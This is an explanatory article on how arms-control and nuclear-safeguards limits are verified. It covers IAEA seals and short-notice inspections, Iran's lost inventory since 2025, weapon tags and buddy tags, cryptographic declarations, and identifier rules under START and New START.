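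A fire or a long power cut can disable a camera and an electronic seal at the same time, so their failures are not always independent. Two measures that work on different principles are therefore better than two of the same kind. The availability figure covers breakdowns and is of little use for judging how well the equipment would resist a deliberate attack.

An adversary with enough time, skill and access can defeat a seal, so the IAEA and outside experts look for weaknesses in each device before the agency authorizes it. Cameras and electronic seals authenticate their data so that inspectors can tell whether it came from the right device and is unaltered. Devices connected to headquarters also send regular data on their condition, which may expose tampering before the next visit.

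A second measure is especially valuable just before fuel becomes permanently inaccessible. Finland is building a plant to put spent fuel into canisters for burial deep underground. For this project, the IAEA and the European Commission have developed a prototype that automatically matches the operator's declarations with records from the safeguards equipment. Such a system can notify the operator that the two agree before an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut.

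### Declarations in advance, visits at short notice

Seals and cameras work poorly for material that workers handle every day. A factory making reactor fuel may receive drums, open them and ship finished assemblies within weeks. If the operator knows the date of every inspection, it can prepare the stock and the records beforehand.

Some plants therefore send their declarations to an electronic mailbox. The operator regularly enters what it has received, produced and shipped, and can't change an entry later without leaving a trace. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random days and compare the entries with what they find, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. It also has to keep the declared items at the plant for an agreed period, since otherwise it could claim that any missing item had just been shipped.

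Suppose that period is ten days and inspectors come on six random days a year. If the operator declares one drum that doesn't exist, the chance that a visit falls within those ten days is about 15%. If it does this in ten separate periods a year, the chance of a visit during at least one of them rises to about 85%. These figures assume the inspectors always check the false drum when they come, but they show why the method is stronger against repeated cheating than against a single theft.

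Short-notice inspections also have practical limits. Inspectors need visas, transport and an escort at the site, and an operator who learns of a visit a day ahead may still have time to hide something small. The mailbox helps because the operator can't use the warning to rewrite earlier declarations.

### How much the agency checks

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about eight seals per field verification. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

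For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of two to three per site. The agency concentrates on the most sensitive material, so some sites get many more visits than others. A typical site has no inspector present for most of the year, and the agency depends on its equipment to show what happened between visits.

That equipment is expensive. By mid-2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 items on its register, and they had cost more than €259 million. Reviewing the recordings also takes staff time. The agency has approved image-recognition software for use at seven Canadian facilities, and the software substantially reduces the hours inspectors spend on review there.

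### When continuity breaks

A forklift may break a seal, or workers may have to cut one in an emergency. The state must then normally notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. If a seal is broken or there is a gap in the pictures, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement, even though there may be no material missing. The IAEA then verifies the material itself to determine whether any is missing.

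Equipment can sometimes preserve continuity through a war. In Ukraine, fighting has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities, but cameras, seals and unattended instruments have helped the agency keep track of the nuclear material there. Transfers of spent fuel to a new central store at Chornobyl were suspended in 2022 but have resumed, and the agency monitors that store with unattended instruments that transmit data remotely. These arrangements depend on the host government wanting the monitoring to continue.

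### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA has lost track of material in Iran that could be used for weapons. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. At 60%, those 440.9 kg contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg.

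Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of July the agency reminded Iran that a check was already overdue under the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

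Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025 and later to several undamaged facilities in Tehran, but Iran did not let them into the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material. In November the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency "has lost continuity of knowledge in relation to the previously declared inventories" at those sites. Restoring it would require Iran to report what remained there and inspectors to verify the report.

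Satellite images were a poor substitute for access. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. When the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran answered that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency had not found that Iran diverted the material, but it had warned Iran in January that without reports and access it could not conclude that none had been diverted.

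An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran that month raised hopes that inspectors would return. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the accord gave them access, although an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them. Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Grossi's first aim would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether anything was missing. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported that in September the agency asked the United Nations to hold Iran accountable for failing to comply with safeguards.

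By mid-November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. The agency said it was ready to return at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September, but its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so they could not learn there what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60%.

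If inspectors return, intact seals could still save them some work. A single-use seal needs no power, so it can preserve evidence even after the cameras stop. If inspectors find a container undamaged and its seal genuine and unbroken, they may be able to rely on the old measurement. They would have to measure everything else again and compare the total with the figures for June 2025. If bombing scattered or buried some of the uranium, they would need to estimate those losses before they could judge whether a shortfall meant that Iran had removed any.

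A new inventory would also miss anything that never entered the accounts. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

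The gap is longer for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them. Even if they could count every centrifuge Iran showed them today, they could not reliably say how many it had built since then.

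## How do tags make a numerical limit checkable?

A seal suits a cask that stays in one store for decades. It is little help with mobile missiles, which crews keep moving to hide them from an enemy, or with tanks, which leave their bases to train. Early arms treaties limited missile silos, bombers and submarines, which satellites could count. Fetter and Garwin wrote in 1989 because governments hoped to limit newer weapons, such as mobile and cruise missiles, that were too small or too well hidden for satellites to count.

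### From a limit to a ban

A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit. One photograph of a missile proves a violation if the treaty bans that missile, but not if the treaty allows 500, since the missile may be one of the 500. The other side then has to show that at least 501 exist, and its critics can dispute any count of missiles that keep moving.

With 500 tags, one for each permitted missile, a single untagged missile is again enough to prove a violation. The evidence could come from an inspector, a satellite, or a citizen who reports their own government. Inspectors can also visit one site at a time, so the owner never has to reveal where all its missiles are at once.

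A real ban also ends all legal training, testing and repair, so none of these can conceal a violation. Tags do not give a limit this advantage, because soldiers can train on the permitted tanks and then fight in hidden tanks of the same model.

A tagging system needs exactly as many tags as permitted weapons, a way to tie each tag to one weapon, and a procedure for checking that tags are genuine. Fetter and Garwin, in *Tags* (1990), a chapter on the treaty then being negotiated to limit conventional forces in Europe, calculated how much difference genuine tags make. They imagined 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites, identified by painted numbers. The owner secretly adds 2,000 tanks and gives them numbers already used on tanks at other sites. Each week inspectors visit two sites and read a tenth of the numbers at each. They discover the fraud only if they read the same number on two tanks,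 which has about a 1.4% chance of happening each week, or 50% over a year.

If nobody can copy the tags, the extra tanks have no valid tags. Each site then holds 400 legal tanks and 40 illegal ones, and inspectors who check 40 tanks at random at a single site have a 98% chance of finding at least one illegal tank.

### What a good tag must do

Fetter and Garwin listed nine requirements, most of which guard against a particular trick or objection.

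| Requirement | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the tag undetected | The owner makes extra tags for extra weapons |
| Nobody can fool the tag reader | An untagged weapon appears to have a valid tag |
| Nobody can move the tag undetected | The owner moves tags to the weapons that inspectors are about to see |
| The tag does not help the other side locate weapons in real time | The other side uses it to aim an attack |
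| The tag reveals only what verification requires | The other side learns, for example, how many weapons are out of order |
| The tag is reliable and rarely gives a false alarm | Honest owners face accusations, and cheaters can blame a fault |
| The tag does not interfere with the weapon | The owner refuses to fit it |
| The tag survives heat, cold, vibration and some abuse | Tags fail in ordinary use |
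| The tag costs at most a few percent of the weapon's price | Governments refuse to pay |

One way to prevent copying is to use a pattern that nobody can reproduce. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag in which glitter paint covers a serial number. An inspector lights the glitter from several angles, and a computer compares the reflections with the original record. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because a counterfeiter who knows it would still have to place every flake in the right position.

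An electronic tag can instead use secret numbers to guard against copying. The inspector sends a code that works only for that tag and that reading. The tag replies with its serial number, a count of previous readings and a secret number, then erases that number. The inspector compares the reply with a master list. An owner who listens to the whole exchange still can't copy the tag, because the next reading will use a different secret number.

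A tag can be removable as long as removing it leaves a trace. For example, part of it could melt or change color when it touches the solvent for its glue. An inspector standing next to the weapon can easily check that the reply comes from the tag in front of them. For remote readings, the reply should include the time and the tag's location.

Targeting is harder to deal with. A radio beacon on every tank would let satellites count the tanks, but also let warheads home in on them. The owner could switch the beacons off in a crisis, but the other side might take that as preparation for war, or feel pressure to attack before the signals stopped. Fetter and Garwin preferred beacons that transmit rarely and at random. If each weapon signals once every ten days and moves every day, the other side knows the current location of only about 10% of them.

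Some of these requirements conflict. Hidden features, such as an unusual mix of isotopes in one part, would help inspectors recognize counterfeits. But an owner will want to know everything about a foreign device on its missiles. The inspecting side could supply twice as many tags as necessary and let the owner take apart a random half. This would expose cameras, transmitters or explosives, but it could not prove that the tags have no secret features.

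Serial numbers create a similar conflict, because they let the other side follow the history of each weapon. Identical tags would avoid this, but they are harder to protect. It would be worthwhile for a counterfeiter to destroy a few of them to learn secrets that work for all the others, whereas destroying a unique tag only reveals how to copy the tag that was just lost.

Cost is less of a problem. Fetter and Garwin assumed a price of $15,000 a tag, about as much as a new car in 1990. Tagging the more than 140,000 tanks, guns, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters that NATO wanted to allow in Europe would have cost about $2 billion, compared with the hundreds of billions that governments spent on their forces each year.

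### The fender and the turret

A tag limits only the part it is attached to. Suppose inspectors put a perfect tag on the fender of a tank. The owner could drive the tank past a checkpoint to a secret warehouse, unbolt the fender and bring it back for the next tank. This way, one genuine tag could get any number of tanks past the inspectors.

The turret is a better place for a tag than a fender because it makes up much of a tank's value and is difficult to remove or hide. An owner with 500 tagged turrets has 500 usable tanks, however many fenders it has. For the same reasons, Fetter and Garwin suggested tagging the barrel of an artillery piece, the engine block of an armored personnel carrier and the engines of a combat aircraft. Helicopters were more difficult because they have no suitable major external part.

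Missiles are a problem too, because a tag on the outside could disturb their flight. Many travel in canisters, which inspectors could tag instead, but a tagged canister might hold a decoy or a different missile on each trip. Inspectors would also need a seal, or a sensor that detects when someone opens the canister, and the owner would have to agree to remove missiles only at designated depots. This combines the tag with the methods inspectors use for spent fuel.

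Soldiers are easier to identify because each has a unique thumbprint. Fetter and Garwin described an identity card that could record its holder's print only in the first few days after it was issued, so that an army could not keep blank cards to give to soldiers about to meet an inspector. But if inspectors met an armed man in uniform without a card, his government could say that he was a police officer. Tags work only if the treaty clearly defines which people or objects need them.

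### A hundred untagged missiles

Fetter and Garwin used an example to show how few inspections might be enough. In it, an owner has put 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area where its permitted missiles also operate. At each inspection, inspectors search a randomly chosen 1% of the area, with a 20% chance of spotting each missile in the part they search.

For any one missile, the chance of discovery in one inspection is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, so it escapes 99.8% of the time. The owner gets away with the violation only if all 100 missiles escape. If the missiles are scattered independently, the chance of that is 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 82%. One inspection therefore has an 18% chance of exposing the violation. For n inspections, the formula is:

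chance of discovery = 1 − 0.998^(100 × n)

Four inspections a year for two years make eight, which gives a chance of 80%. The table also shows the result for a smaller violation.

| Inspections | 100 untagged missiles | 10 untagged missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 15% |
| 16 | 96% | 27% |

The number of permitted missiles does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for a large force as for a small one.

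The 80% figure depends on the missiles being scattered. If the owner parked all 100 in one patch covering 1% of the area, inspectors would find them only if they chose that patch, and their chance of doing so over eight inspections would be about 8%. But parking the missiles together would make them easier to destroy in an attack, which mobile missiles are meant to avoid. The example also assumes that the owner lets inspectors search wherever they choose.

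### Rosters that stay closed

A genuine tag shows that a tank is permitted, but not that it is permitted where inspectors found it. If a treaty also limits the number of tanks in each zone, inspectors need a roster of which tags belong where. An army may not want to hand over the roster, because it would show where its forces are weak. Fetter and Garwin imagined a neutral judge who keeps the roster and answers only yes or no to questions such as whether tank number 1197 may be in zone 11. They suggested that cryptography could replace the judge.

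The physicist Richard Garwin described such a system in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990). Each battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its weapons and their identification numbers every day. When inspectors chose a battalion, its government would disclose that battalion's list and the key. The inspectors would encrypt the disclosed list and check that the result matched the file they already had. Like the electronic mailboxes at fuel factories, the encrypted lists would commit the government to its figures in advance.

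The inspectors would then search the battalion's area and compare the first 23 weapons they found with the list. If a tenth of the weapons there were unlisted, there would be only about a 9% chance that all 23 were on the list. Without individual tags, inspectors at a battalion with 200 declared tanks would have to find more than 200 before they had any evidence of a violation.

For nuclear weapons, a roster is even more sensitive. *Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a chapter of a study by the US National Academies, described four levels of detail that a state could declare: its total number of weapons, the number of each type and status, the number at each facility, or the serial number, type, status and location of every weapon. The most detailed level would be the most useful to inspectors, but it could also help an enemy plan a surprise attack. The study suggested that cryptographic tools could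 let a state control who sees which part.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a tool, developed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea might see this as a list of targets. The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. It isn't feasible to work out the text from the code or to find a second text with the same code.

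Suppose a state has four sites. It adds a secret random number to each site's entry so that inspectors can't discover the contents by hashing guesses and checking for a match. It then hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes those two results together. It publishes only the final hash. To reveal site 4 later, the state hands over that site's entry with its random number, the hash for site 3, and the combined hash for sites 1 and 2. Inspectors use these to recalculate the final hash. If it matches the published one, site 4 was in the original declaration, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the other three sites.

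The version for North Korea would have an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, although the country probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites. The other entries would record that nothing is there. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had not, a special inspection would follow. The code cannot show that an entry is true, so inspectors would still have to visit the sites, where they could also tag what they found.

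Warheads move between sites and need regular maintenance, so a fixed roster soon goes out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposed a "Warhead Passport" with a new entry for every event in a warhead's life. When the United States moved or repaired a warhead, it would send Russia a code for an entry containing the date, place, work done and other details. Each entry would include the code of the one before it, so nobody could later rewrite the history unnoticed.

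Each code would come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the proof would show that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took no longer than the treaty allows. At agreed intervals, Russia could pick some of the codes and ask to see particular details. Until then, it could not tell which entries belonged to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there were.

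In tests of a prototype, a proof took about 33 minutes to produce and less than 25 milliseconds to check. The system uses an American and a Russian hash function together because neither country trusts the other's, and it remains secure as long as at least one of the two functions is secure.

These proofs show that the entries are consistent with each other and with the rules, but not that a warhead is at its recorded location. A state could keep a perfect passport for a dummy, or none for a real warhead. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have good reason to keep accurate databases, since losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose false records. This is a good reason to expect few careless mistakes, but it is a weaker safeguard against a state that deliberately keeps accurate records for itself and false ones for the treaty. Perry and Zhukov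 accept that their system would have to work alongside on-site inspections.

### The buddy tag

A government may refuse to let anyone attach a foreign device to a nuclear warhead, for reasons of safety and secrecy. In the early 1990s Sandia developed the idea of a "buddy tag", which stays near the warhead but does not touch it. Richard Garwin compared it to a driver's license, which a driver must be able to produce without delay. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser et al., 2017) describes how Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea and built a prototype.

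The owner receives one buddy tag for each declared warhead and must keep as many tags as warheads at every site. Once inspectors announce a visit, no warheads or tags may enter or leave the site. Staff switch on the tags within a fixed time, and a sensor in each one starts detecting movement. When the inspectors arrive, they check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened it and that it has not moved since the announcement. They then count the warheads by eye, without touching them, and compare the total with the number of tags.

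The motion sensor prevents the owner from bringing in tags from another site to cover a surplus. Any tag can stand for any warhead, so inspectors cannot follow a particular warhead around the country. The designers dropped Fetter and Garwin's rule against moving a tag from one weapon to another and instead banned moving tags between sites once an inspection has begun.

In an earlier presentation with the same title, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a state that declares 50 warheads but keeps 60 at two sites. However the state divides its 50 tags, at least one site will have fewer tags than warheads. If inspectors choose between the two sites at random, they have at least an even chance of finding the violation on their first visit. Buddy tags can also help an honest state show that warheads it has sent to a third site for maintenance belong to the declared 50, because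 their tags went with them.

The main technical problem was the motion sensor, which has to detect someone moving the tag slowly and carefully but ignore ordinary vibration. The team required the prototype to raise an alarm if it moved more than 1 meter and not to if it moved less than 0.75 meters, though it described these figures as arbitrary. Preliminary software distinguished a movement from background noise in sample data from 2016. As of the 2017 report, the team still needed more tests to establish how well the tag performed.

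Three experts reviewed the design for Sandia. According to their reviews, the owner might shift a tag a little, rotate it and shift it again, so that the movements would appear to cancel out. The sensor should therefore track rotation as well as movement in all directions. The experts also raised the possibility of using a cheap GPS receiver, which is accurate to about 2.5 meters. That would not meet the 1-meter requirement, but if the receiver could get a signal, it would be enough to show that a tag had not come from a site many kilometers away.

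The prototype was also expensive, with a sensor listed at $8,600 in 2016 and a custom-made case that cost about as much. The batteries lasted a little over 24 hours, but the tag might have to detect movement for 48. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020) describes a later prototype with open-source software and a sensor that is not subject to export controls. Its developers tested this prototype indoors and outdoors.

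If the owner replaces ten warheads with mock-ups and hides the real ones elsewhere, the number of tags still matches the number of objects in the store. Better sensors would not solve this problem. The defendants in the AI server case allegedly used the same trick. DeLand and colleagues suggested sealing the containers or measuring a random sample to confirm that they hold warheads. Either would bring back some of the intrusion that the buddy tag was meant to avoid.

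Inspectors also need to know that nobody has removed a warhead between the announcement and their arrival. Sandia first designed the buddy tag for missiles, which fit into few buildings and are hard to smuggle out. A warhead is much smaller, so inspectors would have to search more places and watch the perimeter more closely. The project did not examine how they would do that.

Some critics asked whether buddy tags add anything to a declaration of how many warheads are at each site. DeLand and colleagues answered that inspectors learn nothing about the rest of the stockpile from a correct count at one site, whereas a tag for every warhead is evidence that those warheads are within the overall limit. The tags might work even if the owner never declared how many warheads were at each site. They have this advantage over a declaration only if the objects that inspectors count are warheads.

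### Hidden stockpiles and refused inspections

Tags can't expose weapons that nobody sees, so an owner could keep untagged tanks in a warehouse until shortly before a war. Fetter and Garwin thought this would be hard to sustain, because a hidden force would have to be a sizable fraction of the legal one to matter militarily. Many people would know about a force that large, and a single accident could expose it. Their argument is more convincing for tanks or missiles than for nuclear warheads, since even a few hidden warheads could matter if both sides had made deep cuts.

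An owner with untagged weapons is also unlikely to let inspectors see them. It can delay a visit or find an excuse to refuse it, so Fetter and Garwin expected that inspectors would hardly ever find an untagged weapon. Inspectors would more often have to act on weaker evidence, such as a refusal, damage to a tag, or trucks leaving a site just before a visit. Tags would still help by forcing the owner to behave suspiciously. But they could raise the standard of proof if other countries came to regard a missing tag as the only acceptable evidence of cheating. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed sites shows how long the uncertainty after a refusal can last.

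Tags can also delay the treaty they are meant to support, because both sides would have to agree on the device, how to attach and read it, and what to do when one fails. In 1990 Fetter and Garwin called tags "a gimmick" that helps only if verification is the obstacle to an agreement. If the real dispute is about something else, a government can use endless technical discussions to avoid it. They advised negotiators to use tags only where agreement would be impossible without them, and to work out the whole inspection system before developing hardware for it. That same year, however, Garwin expected the coming US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons to make wide use of Sandia's glitter tags.

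## Which treaties counted by site, and which identified each weapon?

Garwin's forecast was wrong. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, did not provide for glitter tags or any other protected tag. It required identifiers only on missiles that counted as mobile, and a factory serial number was enough. New START, a later treaty on the same weapons, required serial numbers on every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Three other major treaties relied on counts at declared sites.

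| Treaty and years in force | What it limited | Items and sites | What states declared | What inspectors did | Identifier on each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range (banned) | 2,692 missiles at more than 100 sites | Numbers at each site | Counted, watched destruction, monitored factory gates | No |
| START I, 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers a side; about 60 Russian facilities | Numbers at each site; serial numbers of mobile missiles | Counted, read serial numbers, monitored factory gates | Mobile missiles only |
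| New START, 2011–2026 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side; about 34 Russian facilities | Serial number and location of every missile and bomber | Up to 18 inspections a year | Yes |
| Conventional forces in Europe, from 1992 | Tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, aircraft, helicopters | 78,800 items a bloc; more than 1,000 units | Numbers in each unit and at each site | Counted at a sample of sites, watched destruction | Only during destruction |
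| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | All chemical weapons (banned) | 8.67 million munitions and containers | Inventory of each store | Checked inventories, applied seals, watched destruction | No |

### A ban and two factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared sites and watched both sides destroy them. Because the ban was total, inspectors did not have to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, contrasted this with START, which let both sides keep limited numbers of the same weapons and so created a use for tags.

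The main difficulty was telling the SS-20 from the SS-25. The Soviet Union had to give up the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but could keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a similar first stage. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), the United States developed a neutron detector to help distinguish them, but finished it only after signing the treaty. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors under START and New START later used the same equipment to confirm declarations that objects were non-nuclear.

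US inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gate of the Votkinsk plant, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. This practice, called portal monitoring, continued at Votkinsk under START I. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), whose analysts criticize New START's weaker checks, lists monitoring at both plants among START I's main verification measures.

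*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes a fence around the whole plant and a single gate with scales and measuring devices. Any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through that gate. START I's rules, set out in the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, allowed monitors to confirm the number and type of missiles that the plant declared and check that no others left. The plant had to announce each large load at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate.

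A portal measures the flow into a stock, much as the accountancy tank does at a reprocessing plant. Satellites had allowed only rough estimates of missile production, because they did not cover the plant continuously and could not easily distinguish the vehicles that carried missiles. Monitors at the gate could count each missile as it left, but not those that had left before monitoring began. Woolf notes that the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built.

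INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Years later the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometers, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The dispute was about the missile's range, which can't be determined by counting missiles or checking their identifiers.

### Serial numbers on mobile missiles

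START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with at most 1,100 of those warheads on mobile land-based missiles (State Department, *START Treaty*). Mobile missiles were the hardest to count, and the United States feared that the Soviet Union would hide spares, then add them to the deployed force or use them to reload launchers during a war. The treaty therefore limited each side's spares for mobile forces to 250 missiles and 110 launchers, and required an identifier on every mobile missile.

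The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies with its own technology. In practice, this was the factory's usual serial number. Each country gave the other a list of its numbers and, under the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, had to report changes within five days.

Many mobile missiles travel in launch canisters. New missiles had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner declared which numbers belonged together. Missiles already in service had a number only on the canister. Soviet negotiators said they were not certain of the first-stage numbers and that opening every canister to read them would be too burdensome. The number on these older missiles therefore identified the canister rather than the missile inside, which was the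 weakness Fetter and Garwin had warned about.

Inspectors could check the numbers throughout a missile's life. Monitors read them at the factory gate. The owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving a deployed missile and its launcher to another site, and had to confirm their arrival within 48 hours. After missiles had left their base for an exercise, inspectors could visit and use the numbers to check that the returning missiles belonged there. When a missile left the force, the owner had to destroy it by an agreed procedure that inspectors could verify. A hidden missile would have had to avoid all these checks. Woolf concluded that the system would not have prevented a determined effort to build and hide some extra missiles, but made such an effort more complicated and more likely to fail.

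These rules also covered the American Peacekeeper missile, which was kept in silos. The United States agreed to classify it as mobile so that the Soviet Union would have an American plant to monitor in return for Votkinsk. Inspectors could not read the numbers on missiles in silos without having them lifted out.

### Why START did without protected tags

The United States had meant to use something stronger than serial numbers. Fuller (2006), a former manager of the Energy Department's research on tags, describes the project in *US START TID Development Program*. Sandia began work on a tag for rocket motors in the mid-1980s. In 1988 or 1989, Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, defeated the first version on behalf of the military's Joint Staff. The department then set up a larger program in which one laboratory developed each tag and another tried to defeat it. The researchers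 assumed that a cheater would have great technical skill and an unlimited budget.

The US government spent $30 million on this work over six years. Two designs satisfied its reviewers: an improved glitter tag and an ultrasonic scan that identified each missile by the structure of its casing.

Research on tags lagged behind the negotiations. The United States proposed tagging mobile missiles, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it was not ready to demonstrate its chosen tag to the Soviet side until December 1989. Even then, researchers had concentrated on the tag and its reader and paid less attention to how inspectors would use them. Hill and colleagues confirm that none of the tags was ready for production in 1989. The improved glitter tag had its operational test in April 1992, about nine months after the two governments signed the treaty.

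Some designs also had technical problems. The ultrasonic scanner was very sensitive to its position, and in tests it too often attributed two readings of the same spot to different objects. During an inspection, this could have led to accusations against an honest owner. Another tag responded to a microwave signal with a signature that changed with temperature. Fuller recalled that the military had prepared both surviving designs for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that the laboratory behind the ultrasonic scanner recommended shelving it. The glitter tag came closer to use. The Defense Nuclear Agency stored ten working systems, eight of which needed minor modifications before inspectors could use them in the field.

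Fuller did not know why the government gave up on protected tags. He thought it plausible that one or both countries found them too complicated or too intrusive, or that Washington dropped them for political convenience. The well-documented delays do not fully explain the decision. The neutron detector for the INF Treaty was also unfinished when the leaders signed it, and START I did not take effect until December 1994, which would have left time to complete the glitter tag.

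Portal monitoring probably made protected tags less necessary. At Votkinsk, US monitors saw each new missile and read its number before it joined the force, so the plant could not easily have issued the same number twice. Fetter later wrote in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that START I provides for tags, which is true only if an unprotected serial number counts as a tag.

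### A number on every missile

New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* required an unchangeable identifier on every land-based missile, submarine missile and heavy bomber. As under START I, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology. The owner could also choose the identifier's size, and its escort decided where inspectors stood to read it. For a deployed missile, the owner also had to copy the identifier on or near the launcher, so inspectors could read it without removing the missile from its silo.

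A shared database listed every item at each facility by its number, and the owner had to update it whenever an item moved. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other places, such as storage and repair sites. According to Woolf, Russia had about 34 facilities open to inspection, compared with 60 under START I. The 18 annual inspections could therefore cover about half of the 34, roughly the same share as the 28 comparable inspections under START I.

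START I counted every missile of the same type as carrying the same number of warheads, so it did not matter which one inspectors examined. New START's database instead gave the actual number on each missile. During a base inspection, inspectors could choose one missile, count its warheads under their individual covers and compare the result with that missile's entry, which the serial number helped them identify.

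New START had no portal monitoring. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, but no American inspectors were at the gate to count it. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* listed the loss of checks on mobile missiles among the most significant changes from START I. US officials replied that they had watched Russia's force for 15 years and that Russia was now adding only six or seven missiles a year, down from dozens in the 1980s. A former inspector at Votkinsk recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

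Woolf also reports the objection that the United States could not confirm that each serial number was unique, because Russia supplied the list. Suppose Russia had built a secret missile with the same number as a declared one, 205. It could not safely keep the secret missile at another declared base, because the database listed 205 elsewhere, or beside the declared missile, because inspectors would notice the duplicate. But it could hide the declared missile for a while, update the database, and send the secret one to a repair shop as number 205. Inspectors at the shop would find the expected count of missiles, all with matching serial numbers.

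If the tags were protected, only one of the two missiles could carry the genuine one, so inspectors could discover the substitution. Plain numbers still made cheating harder, because Russia could never show both missiles at once. The numbers helped keep the count of missiles at inspected sites within the declared total, but they did not prove that these were always the same missiles.

### New START without inspectors

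Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but in August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return. In February 2023 it suspended its participation and stopped sending data, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States stopped reporting the locations of its missiles that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

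The missiles still carried serial numbers, but satellites could not read them, and a roster becomes less accurate each time the owner moves, builds or destroys an item. When the treaty ended, the latest Russian data the United States had was about three years old.

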